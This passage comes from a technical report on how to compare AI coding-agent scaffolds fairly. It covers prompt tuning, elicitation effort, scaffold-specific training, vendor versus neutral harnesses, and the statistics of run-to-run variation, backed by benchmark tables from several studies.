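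| Report the spread over paraphrased prompts | Scaffolds that work with any reasonable wording |

Default prompts are right for comparing scaffolds as shipped, because most users never change them. In a comparison of loop designs, however, they carry over any differences in earlier tuning. For example, one scaffold's defaults may have been written in an afternoon, while a company may have refined another's for two years.

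SWE-bench's maintainers run every model on their SWE-bench Bash Only leaderboard in the same minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. They wanted a like-for-like comparison of models, since the entries on their main leaderboard ranged from simple loops to systems that make several attempts and review them. However, *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found in tests on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1 that predefined tools help models that are weak at using bash. A bash-only test therefore puts those models at a disadvantage that their users could easily remove.

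Even a minimal prompt has to include some instructions. Zhu and colleagues separate what the benchmark requires, such as an answer format or a customer-service role, from what the scaffold adds, such as worked examples, planning routines and rules for retrying. This division is useful for comparing loops because both designs can share the benchmark's instructions word for word. Only the part of the prompt that makes one design a planner-executor and the other a ReAct loop then needs tuning.

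Giving each scaffold the same number of prompt-tuning tries can still favour the simpler one. A planner-actor-rater scaffold has three prompts to tune and a ReAct loop has one, so ten tries explore much less of what the planner-actor-rater scaffold could do. Each try also costs more if the scaffold makes more calls. A researcher can equalise tries, money or hours of human attention, but usually not all three, and should report which they chose.

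Automatic optimisers can reword prompts instead of the author. The DSPy library includes optimisers that generate candidate instructions and examples, score them on training tasks and keep the ones that do best. GEPA, a newer method, has a language model read the records of earlier attempts and propose a revised prompt based on what went wrong. The researcher can easily treat systems equally by capping the optimiser at the same number of trials on each. But the choice of optimiser is a source of bias. Rewrites by one vendor's model may suit that vendor's models, and an optimiser that edits only the main prompt can do little for a scaffold whose weak part is its rater.

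To report the spread, researchers run each scaffold with several paraphrases of the same prompt and give the average and range of the results. This removes the best-of-*n* bias because nobody selects a winning prompt. However, five paraphrases require five times as many trials, and the average includes prompts that a careful user would have discarded. This seems the best of the five remedies for claims about loop designs in general, because a claim that planning helps should not depend on one sentence in the planner's instructions.

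### When optimisation changes the ranking

Prompt optimisation can change how models rank against each other, as *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Es, 2025) shows. Es tested nine models as judges, which grade the outputs of other models. Es ran each judge with a plain prompt, with three ways of adding examples, and with an automatically optimised prompt.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite came first with the plain prompt, at 89.53. With the optimised prompt it scored 56.64 and came eighth. GPT-4o mini fell from 84.49 to 51.38, which put it last. Most of the other models improved. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 87.91 to 98.16 and took first place, and GPT-4o rose from 80.63 to 92.86.

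These results are for grading, where a model only gives a verdict, and may not carry over to agents that make dozens of tool calls. They also come from the blog of Ragas, a company that makes evaluation software. Still, losses of 33 points show that an optimiser can make a prompt worse. A simple precaution is to keep the original prompt among the candidates and adopt the new one only if it does better on tasks the optimiser has not used. Under that rule, Flash-Lite would probably have been left with its plain prompt, though Gemini 2.5 Flash would still have overtaken it.

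Adding only a fixed set of examples also changed the ranking in Es's experiment. It moved o3-mini from a tie for third place to first, at 95.76, and lowered Flash-Lite's score to 80.77. Putting two or three worked examples into a shared prompt can therefore favour some models over others, even without an optimiser.

### Separate tasks and the cost of tuning

The best of several scores may be high because its prompt is better or because of luck. In the example with five variants, suppose all five prompts have a true pass rate of 54%, so their scores differ only by chance. The best of three averages 56.4% on the tasks used for tuning but 54% on new tasks. On a set of 100 tasks, chance can easily produce a spread from 50% to 58%.

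The author should therefore tune the prompt on one set of tasks, then run the comparison on another set without changing the prompt. Tasks from the same software project should all go in the same set, because tuning can add facts about a project to the prompt ("run the tests with this command") that help on all of that project's tasks but only on those. Choosing the best scaffold for each model needs the same precaution, which Yao and colleagues took in Harness-Bench.

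Keeping tuning tasks separate from test tasks matters even more when whole scaffolds are tuned automatically. In *self improving coding agent harness*, Judgment Labs, which sells tools for agent developers, describes giving GPT-5-nano an empty file and having it write a coding agent. In each round, the model proposed variants of the strongest earlier versions, and the company ran them on 820 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2. A search like this can change tools, memory and error recovery as well as wording, so it has many more ways to fit those tasks. A fair test of the winning scaffold would need tasks from outside the 820.

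Tuning also costs money, and a report that leaves it out makes a heavily tuned scaffold look cheaper than it is. Trying ten prompt variants on 50 tasks each, at a dollar per trial, costs $500. That adds a dollar per task if the buyer goes on to run 500 tasks, but only a cent if they run 50,000. Because the added cost depends on the buyer's usage, the useful figures to publish are the number of variants tried, the number of trials for each and the total spent. If the tuned prompt stops working when the next model comes out, the buyer has to pay for tuning again.

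### Elicitation effort

People who evaluate models for dangerous abilities call this kind of work *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show as much of its ability as possible. It covers prompts, tools, time limits, retries and anything else that raises the score. Pimpale and colleagues gave an early measure of its effect in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). One model scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation.

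That 29-point gap is larger than many differences between successive models. It reflects many changes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of better wording, and it dates from a time when models needed more help from their scaffolds. Changes to the test setup still raise scores, though by less. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits for this benchmark, and scores rose significantly, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Anyone who compared an older model tested before the upgrade with a newer one tested afterwards would have attributed some of the upgrade's effect to the newer model.

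Model developers choose how much elicitation to put into the scores they publish. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) discusses a week in which Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models. On the published benchmarks, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 looked like the best model for agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6 and well ahead of Fable 5.1. Marie doubts that ranking and complains that developers publish such results with very little information about scaffolds, prompts, tools or sampling.

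### Models trained inside one scaffold

A developer can also tune the model to the scaffold by training it on records of successful trials in that scaffold. Changing the prompt afterwards does not undo this training. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, measured how well such training carries over to other scaffolds. They built a software layer between the scaffold and the model that translates each request, so that one model can run in several scaffolds without any change to the scaffolds.

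They tested four open models of about 30 billion parameters that other groups had trained for coding, along with the two general models those groups had started from. Two of the four were trained on trials in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold that supplies most public training data of this kind. Nex-N1 was trained on a mixture of formats, and SERA-32B was trained on data from another source. The table gives pass rates on SWE-bench Verified, in percent, with at most 100 turns per trial.

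| Model | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (starting model) | 29.0 | 8.0 | 18.4 | 23.2 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 37.6 | 8.4 | 44.2 |
| SERA-32B | 54.2 | 26.4 | 35.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 15.6 | 26.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (starting model) | 25.2 | 14.0 | 27.6 | 26.8 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7 | 20.4 | 35.8 | 46.0 |

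Nebius's model, which was trained in OpenHands, lost 3.7 points in Claude Code, 13.9 in OpenCode and 29.3 in mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego's model lost 8.4 points in Claude Code and 44.2 in OpenCode. The 44.2-point drop occurred because OpenCode could not parse the model's tool-call format, so most of those trials contained no usable action.

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that the training caused the divergence, because the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 28 to 44 points for the trained models and only 14 to 21 for the starting models. The table supports a weaker conclusion, since Qwen3-32B, which had no such training, scored only 28% as high in mini-SWE-agent as in OpenHands, while SWE-Lego's trained version scored 71% as high. Every trained model also beat its starting model in every scaffold, except for SWE-Lego's model in OpenCode, so "losing performance" here means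 gaining less than in OpenHands.

For all four trained models, the scores in the OpenHands column come from other sources, while Thangarajah and colleagues ran the other three scaffolds themselves. Part of the drop may therefore be due to a difference in elicitation or settings.

Their own training experiment avoids that problem. They collected 576 successful trials by GLM-4.7 in Claude Code, each with a plan followed by its execution, and trained Qwen3-Coder-30B on them. Then they tested the model before and after, without asking it for a plan:

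| Scaffold | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42.8 | 52.8 | +10.0 |
| OpenCode | 46.0 | 47.6 | +1.6 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 35.4 | 39.2 | +3.8 |

This model scored highest in OpenCode before the training, by 3.2 points, and highest in Claude Code afterwards, by 5.2 points. Each score comes from one attempt per task, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the gain in Claude Code is far larger than the other two. The gain also held in a later version of Claude Code, where the trained model scored 54.6%.

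Thangarajah and colleagues believe that the model learned planning habits, such as how to divide the work and when to stop exploring, and that these habits fit some scaffolds better than others. That is plausible, but part of the problem is more superficial, since the tool format was incompatible. They recommend publishing scores from several scaffolds, including at least one that the model did not train in. With closed models, outsiders usually can't tell which scaffolds those are.

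### Vendors' own scaffolds against neutral ones

If vendors train and tune their models for their own scaffolds, those models should do better there than in a neutral scaffold. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested this on 80 private tasks. It ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's claude-agent-sdk and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex SDK, then ran both models in deepagents, a scaffold that works with models from any vendor. Each combination of model and scaffold attempted every task twice, with a separate virtual machine for each attempt.

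The tasks came from a suite of 256. Arjmandi's company took 179 from its own unpublished code and the other 77 from programming contests held after the models' training data ended. In a screening run, both vendors' systems attempted the whole suite, and on 24 tasks one vendor's system succeeded where the other's failed. All 24 went into the final set, along with 28 that both solved and 28 that both failed. The averages therefore apply to this selection and not to coding work in general.

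| Model | Vendor's scaffold | deepagents | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 points | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 points | −4.4 to +6.9 |

Both intervals include zero, so the study found no clear advantage for either kind of scaffold. It did not show that they are equal. The intervals leave room for an advantage of about seven points for the vendor's scaffold with either model. After cutting the number of attempts from three to two, Arjmandi expected to detect only differences of about 12 points. The near-zero average for Opus also combines opposite results on repository and contest tasks. (An error in the token records, corrected in September 2026, affected the study's cost figures but not its pass rates.)

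The result for Opus also depends on how the study counted timeouts. Each trial had a 20-minute limit, which Opus reached in 32 of its 160 trials in deepagents and in only one in Anthropic's scaffold. The grader scored whatever code the agent had written by then, and 11 of the 32 passed. If the study had counted those 11 as failures, as a design document written before the runs specified, deepagents would have fallen to about 43% and Anthropic's scaffold would have led by almost 6 points. Scoring unfinished work is the better rule for judging whether the code is correct, but a user who needs an agent to finish within 20 minutes would prefer to count timeouts as failures.

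Figures from November 2026 suggest larger differences. Ramp, a business-software company, ran models both in their vendors' scaffolds and in a generic one that offered only a bash shell. The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) reproduces Ramp's chart and lists the models with the largest and smallest losses. The index in the table is a general measure of ability from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

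| Model | Index | Vendor's scaffold | Generic scaffold | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

The choice of scaffold changes the ranking. GPT-6.1 Terra beats Opus 5.5 by 2.6 points when each runs in its vendor's scaffold, but trails it by 10.6 points when both run in the generic scaffold.

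micjm suggests that abler models have less need of their own scaffold. Across 13 models, the index accounts for about 30% of the variation in the losses, with a p-value of 0.051, so the trend is suggestive at best. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder are one index point apart, yet one lost 9.8 points and the other 0.8. The vendor may matter as much as ability does. Two of the three biggest losers are OpenAI's, and the two strongest models, which lost almost nothing or gained, are both Anthropic's.

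Ramp competes with the vendors whose scaffolds it tested, because it offers a coding agent on its Inspect website that lets customers choose the model. Independent replication would therefore be useful, though the results don't obviously favor Ramp's product.

Older results also suggest that OpenAI's models depend on OpenAI's scaffold. The Center for AI Safety, in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, found that GPT models consistently scored higher in Codex CLI than in Terminus 2, which gives them a bare shell. The gap was 25% for GPT-5 and 4% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, scored 56.7% in Terminus 2, above the 53.4% Anthropic had reported.

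Other tests give the vendors' scaffolds a weaker advantage or none:

- On 26 tasks with images and other media in Harness-Bench, GPT-5.6 Terra had its highest average score in Codex (70.46, against 67.54 in Nanobot). But it earned full credit on six tasks in OpenCode and only four in Codex, so the winner depends on the measure.
- Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval*, which a company ran on its own infrastructure, tested Kimi K3 in twelve configurations with 30 trials each. The model passed 56.7% in Kimi Code, its vendor's scaffold, and 66.7% in OpenAI's Codex. That is a difference of three trials.
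- Among the three scaffolds that Liu and Han tested, OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points on one model and led by 14 on another. Claude Code had no clear advantage with Claude Opus 5.5.

Sources also disagree about how a vendor's scaffold might help. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete* reports that models explore and search 1.5 to 2 times as much in their native scaffolds, and that more investigation is associated with success. Arjmandi, however, counted fewer tool calls in the vendors' scaffolds than in deepagents. The median trial with Opus had 44.5 calls in Anthropic's scaffold and 90.5 in deepagents, and with GPT-5.5 the medians were 51.5 and 75. More activity may mean deeper investigation in one scaffold and wasted steps in another.

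Arjmandi's results and Ramp's probably conflict partly because their "neutral" scaffolds differ. Arjmandi's, deepagents, is a full agent framework, whereas Ramp's generic scaffold and Terminus 2 offer little beyond a shell. If a model loses ten points in a bare shell, the cause may be the loss of its vendor's tuning or just the lack of an editing tool that any good scaffold would supply. Running each model on the same tasks in its vendor's scaffold, a neutral scaffold with a full set of tools, and a bare shell would separate the two explanations.

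## Run-to-run variation and the number of runs needed

Many published gaps between scaffolds are only a few points, and a single system's score can change by that much between identical runs. Researchers need to know the size of this variation before they can attribute a gap to the scaffold.

### Why identical runs differ

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output, but the output often still varies between runs.

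The cause is that computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. In standard computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the computer adds the first two numbers first, and to 0.6 if it adds the last two first. A provider's server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the sums. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digit can decide which one the software picks. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, variation in batch size is the main reason that nearly all providers' outputs vary at temperature zero. Willison, a software developer who summarised the post, was convinced by its case against the more common explanation, that processor cores finish in an unpredictable order.

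Agents add further sources of variation. A search engine may return different pages, or a command may time out in one trial and finish in another. If a language model grades the work, the grades vary too. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work with images and tools, the scores of two agents varied across complete reruns with standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points. Regrading a fixed set of trials gave similar standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points, though each figure comes from only three repetitions.

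Small differences between runs grow because every token becomes part of the input for the next one, and every tool call determines what the agent reads. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example from Django, a Python web framework. Two trials of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. One continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first agent guessed a file path, searched only that file, and later inserted its new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

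Such splits happen early. With the model DeepSWE-preview in a simple scaffold, the median pair of trials first differed at the 5th token at temperature 1 and at the 56th at temperature 0, so lowering the temperature delayed the split but did not prevent it. Bjarnason and colleagues expect more variation on longer tasks because differences have more time to grow, but they did not test this.

### How far the scores spread

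Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, ten times each, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 trials. One scaffold was their own minimal nano-agent, and the other was R2E-Gym, in which DeepSWE-preview was trained. The table gives the mean pass rate in percent and the standard deviation of the ten runs.

| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
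|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Within each row and scaffold, the best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. The standard deviation is a better figure to publish than this range, because the range depends on the number of runs. For normally distributed scores, it averages about 3.1 standard deviations with ten runs but only 1.1 with two. Setting the temperature to zero never lowered the standard deviation, and DeepSWE-preview scored 11 points lower in nano-agent at that setting.

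Some scaffold effects in the table are so large that one run in each scaffold would reveal them. Devstral-2 scored about 29 points lower in R2E-Gym than in nano-agent. DeepSWE-preview at its usual temperature scored only 3 points higher in R2E-Gym than in nano-agent, and a researcher who ran it once in each scaffold would get the order wrong about one time in twenty.

To find how many runs a comparison needs, Bjarnason and colleagues use a standard formula. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference between two systems, each system needs

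*n* = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)² runs.

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false positives to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each system, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. For a 1-point difference, the smallest observed σ (0.7) would require 8 runs of each system and the largest (1.8) would require 51.

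Run-to-run variation is larger on a single task, because it can't average out across tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They scored each program by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a late flight above an on-time one. They ran three agents with each of two models, 52 times per combination, and excluded runs that broke the task's rules. The six combinations' average scores differed by at most 0.0095, which is less than the typical standard deviation between runs of the same combination, 0.0107.

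They then worked out what a smaller study would have found. With three runs of each system, the weaker of two agents on the same model came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. By essentially the same formula as above, detecting the widest gap between agents on one model would take 39 to 113 runs of each agent, depending on the model. A larger model raised the average by 0.0091, which is 7.1 standard errors from zero, but the smaller model still came out ahead 28% of the time when each was run once.

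The larger model improved an agent called pi more than twice as much as it improved the other two agents. Detecting an interaction like this takes about twice as many runs of each system as detecting an equally large scaffold effect on one model, because the interaction is the difference between two effects and includes the noise of both.

### Variation between tasks and within a task

The 9-run figure applies to one fixed set of 500 tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, objects that the spread between reruns doesn't capture the error from the choice of tasks, because every rerun uses the same ones. Someone who wants to know whether planning helps on software tasks in general has to allow for both this error and the variation between runs.

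Suppose two scaffolds with the same model attempt *n* tasks, *k* times each. On any one task, each scaffold has some chance of passing. The difference between the two chances varies from task to task, and σ²_between is the variance of that difference. Even on one task, outcomes vary from trial to trial. A scaffold with chance *p* of passing has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and σ²_within is the sum of this quantity for the two scaffolds, averaged over tasks. The standard error of the difference in pass rate is then

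SE = √((σ²_between + σ²_within/*k*)/*n*).

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this formula for when both systems have the same number of runs. Adding runs shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both.

The *flip rate*, the share of tasks that pass in one run and fail in another, gives a quick estimate of both variances. The average flip rate of the two scaffolds' reruns estimates σ²_within. Swapping one scaffold for the other flips more tasks than a rerun does, by an amount equal to σ²_between plus the square of the average difference. If reruns flip 20% of tasks, a scaffold swap flips 24%, and the two scaffolds have equal average scores, then σ²_within is 0.20 and σ²_between is 0.04. With 100 tasks, those values give the following standard errors, in points:

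| Runs of each scaffold | SE, for new tasks | Difference detectable 80% of the time | SE, for the same 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 13.7 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 9.1 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 5.6 | 0 |

The standard error for new tasks cannot fall below 2.0 points, however many runs the researcher does, because the 100 tasks are only a sample of those the scaffolds might face. This floor does not apply if the question is only which scaffold is better on these 100 tasks. If σ²_between were also 0.04 on SWE-bench Verified, its 500 tasks would lower the floor to 0.9 points, and the smallest difference reliably detectable for new tasks would be 2.5 points. Nine runs would then detect a 2-point difference on those 500 tasks, but no number of runs would reliably show that the difference holds for other tasks.

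When more tasks are available, adding tasks is better than adding runs. For the same 300 trials, running 300 tasks once gives a standard error of 2.8 points, while running 100 tasks three times gives 3.3. Detecting a 5-point difference 80% of the time takes about 750 tasks with one run each, or 335 tasks with three. Few agent benchmarks have 750 tasks, so researchers usually run every available task and then repeat the whole set.

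Researchers disagree about how much repetition helps. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem for each of two prompts. They found that even unlimited reruns would narrow a typical model's confidence interval by only 14%, because about 80% of the problems had the same pass-or-fail result all five times. But Wang found that results usually vary more between runs of the same task than between tasks, so averaging several runs makes comparisons much more precise.

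Zhou and colleagues and Wang disagree mostly because they measured different things. Zhou and colleagues scored one model at a time, where the differences between easy and hard problems dominate, and they used a low temperature of 0.3. Wang measured the difference between two models on each task, which removes the difficulty that both models share. In one of Wang's examples, which compared two models trained from the same starting point, the variation between SWE-bench tasks contributed a standard error only a sixth as large as the variation within them. Two scaffolds around one model are also similar systems, so repeated runs are probably more useful in a scaffold comparison than Zhou and colleagues' result suggests.

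Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce the number of runs needed. Miller points out that it can turn variation within tasks, which averaging over runs removes, into variation between tasks, which remains. For example, at temperature zero a model will always be right on a true-or-false question that it otherwise answers correctly 60% of the time, and always wrong on one that it otherwise answers correctly 40% of the time.

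### Testing a difference

Task difficulty affects both scaffolds, so the analysis should be a *paired comparison*, which compares their outcomes on each task. Both scaffolds must receive the same task in the same state. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes abandoning a planned paired analysis because one side would have worked on a transformed copy of the repository under the same task name.

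The usual method for comparing one run of each scaffold is *McNemar's test*, which ignores tasks that both scaffolds pass or both fail. If the scaffolds are equally good, each remaining task is as likely to favour one as the other. With 45 tasks and a flip rate of 13%, about 6 tasks remain. If all 6 favour the same scaffold, its lead is 13 points and the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03, which is only just significant. If they split 5 to 1, the p-value is 0.22. With 445 tasks and a flip rate of 14%, about 62 tasks remain, and a 40 to 22 split gives the same p-value of 0.03 with a lead of only 4 points.

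When each scaffold has been run several times, a researcher can use a *bootstrap* to calculate a confidence interval for the difference in pass rate. The computer draws as many tasks as the set contains, at random with replacement, keeps all the trials of each task it draws, and calculates the difference. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. It draws whole tasks because repeated trials of one task are not independent observations. Zhou and colleagues found that treating all trials as independent made the interval for a model's score about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the same problems.

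Resampling a handful of runs instead of tasks is unreliable. Jarmak cites a reinforcement learning experiment in which a bootstrap over fewer than ten runs gave about 10% false positives instead of the intended 5%. If tasks come in related groups, such as several bugs from one software project, the bootstrap should resample whole groups. Miller found that accounting for groups made the standard error up to three times as large on reading-comprehension benchmarks.

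Comparing many scaffolds on many models also requires correcting for the number of tests. Testing every pair of three scaffolds on each of five models takes 15 tests. If no scaffold were better and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 54%. *Holm's method* corrects for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, and treating differences as significant until a result exceeds 0.05.

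A p-value above 0.05 does not show that two scaffolds are equally good, since a small study would miss most real differences. To support a claim of equality, the researcher chooses a margin, such as 5 points, and checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference in scores lies between −5 and +5. If it does, the data exclude a difference larger than the margin; otherwise, they don't support the claim.

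### Scaffold swaps compared with reruns

Liu and Han used reruns as a control in *What Does a Harness Buy? Tokens, Mostly* (2026). They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that annotators had expected to take more than an hour. They reran every model in at least one scaffold, and five of the seven in all three. The table gives the number of tasks passed in each run, out of 45 unless marked otherwise.

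| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 of 44 | 17, 18 | 19 of 43, 20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |

Each scaffold leads on two models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tie on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Averaged over the seven models, the three pairs of scaffolds differ by 0.4, 1.1 and 1.5 points, and the confidence interval for each difference includes zero. The gap between scaffolds can also change from one run to the next. On HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent led OpenCode by five tasks in the first run, but all three scaffolds passed 24 tasks in the second.

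On these tasks, the median rerun and the median scaffold swap each flipped 13% of outcomes, while changing the model flipped 26%. The agents' edits followed the same pattern. Liu and Han measured the overlap between the sets of files edited in two trials, where 1 means identical sets. The overlap was 0.80 after a rerun, 0.79 after a scaffold swap and 0.74 after a model swap.

They also looked for tasks that one scaffold reliably wins. With the two Qwen models, 12 comparisons of two scaffolds on the same task produced a winner in both runs. The same scaffold won both times in 5 of them, and the winner changed in the other 7, which is about what chance would give.

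Equal flip rates are good evidence that the scaffolds don't have very different strengths, but weak evidence against a small overall gain. A scaffold that raised the chance of passing by 5 percentage points on every task would increase the flip rate by 0.05², or 0.25 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point gain takes many tasks and a direct comparison of pass rates.

Liu and Han therefore ran four of the models on 447 other tasks from the same benchmark and could score 445 of them. The table gives the differences in points, with 90% intervals. The differences for Claude Opus 5.5 cover the 391 tasks that all three scaffolds completed.

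| Model | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code minus OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent minus OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to +1.1) | +2.9 (−0.3 to +6.1) | +4.7 (+1.6 to +7.8) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to +1.0) | +7.9 (+4.8 to +10.9) | +9.2 (+6.1 to +12.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.6 (0.0 to +3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to +1.4) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +2.0 (+0.4 to +3.9) | +1.8 (+0.2 to +3.5) | −0.3 (−1.7 to +1.2) |

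Eight of the twelve intervals lie within ±5 points. The other four all involve OpenCode on a Qwen model. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2, so the data exclude an average difference above 2 points. Liu and Han first set the margin at ±10 points and tightened it to ±5 after these runs, which made their claim harder to establish.

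Within these bounds, the table fits small scaffold effects that vary by model better than it fits no effects. Six of the twelve intervals exclude zero, and chance alone would produce about one. However, the twelve comparisons overlap, and some of the smaller differences don't survive Holm's correction.

The DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash results also show that correcting for multiple tests does not remove the need for a rerun. In the first run on the larger set, the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, with a p-value of 0.008, or 0.024 after Holm's correction for three pairs. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

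Liu and Han found similar results outside software repair, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, their data rule out a difference of more than 2 points between any two scaffolds. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code had the highest score in the first run and the lowest in the second.

### The two exceptions

The clearest scaffold effect in the study is OpenCode's deficit of 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger task set. Liu and Han suspect the cause is its output cap of 32,000 tokens per response, because OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue after it hits the cap. Hitting the cap ended 34 of the 447 trials, and 33 of them failed, most without any code changes. Claude Code's cap cut off responses in 52 trials, but it prompted the model to continue and lost only one trial that way. The longest response in mini-SWE-agent was 13,000 tokens.

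Claude Code's cut-off trials, most of which were resumed, passed 69% of the time. If OpenCode's 34 trials had passed at the same rate, OpenCode would have gained about 5 points, so the cap could explain more than half of the deficit.

The direct tests are less conclusive. Liu and Han took 73 tasks on which OpenCode had hit the cap at least once and ran them twice with the old cap and twice with a cap of 131,000 tokens. Passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. The larger cap did better on 18 tasks and worse on 8, with a p-value of 0.076. They also gave OpenCode the instruction to continue that Claude Code uses, and reran 41 tasks that had failed after a cut-off response or with no change to the code. The pass rate was 63%, against 59% for unmodified OpenCode on the same tasks, a difference well within noise.

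These tests are weak. All 41 tasks had failed the first time, yet 59% passed on a rerun with nothing changed, because the model didn't always reason for so long. Only 15% of the modified trials triggered the new instruction, so it had little chance to help. A stronger test would run all 445 tasks several times with each cap, because different trials hit the cap in each run. The cap probably causes part of the deficit, but how much is uncertain. The evidence for the deficit itself is stronger, since OpenCode also trailed Claude Code by 9 points on the 45 hard tasks over two runs.

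The other exception goes the opposite way. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. OpenCode passed 27 tasks in both runs, so one lucky run does not explain the lead. But on the larger set of tasks the lead was 1.8 points, and weighted over all 490 tasks it was about 3 points. Either OpenCode helps this model mainly on hard tasks, or the 14-point figure is too high because it is the largest of 21 differences measured on a small set of tasks.

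### The gap between the best and worst scaffold

Many studies summarise a comparison by the gap between the highest and lowest score. This gap is biased upward because it can't be negative and it compares the luckiest scaffold with the unluckiest. If three scaffolds have equal true scores and independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard error, the gap averages 3/√π ≈ 1.69 standard errors of a single score. With a standard error of 3 points, three equally good scaffolds would appear to differ by about 5 points on average. The average gap rises to 2.70 standard errors for seven scaffolds and 3.08 for ten.

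When all scaffolds attempt the same tasks, they share part of the error, which cancels out in the comparison. The gap between the best and worst of three averages 1.2 times the standard error of a paired difference. In the example with 100 tasks, this average gap is 5.9 points with one run of each scaffold and 3.9 points with three runs. Testing the best against the worst as though the researcher had picked that pair in advance gives a false positive about 12% of the time instead of 5%.

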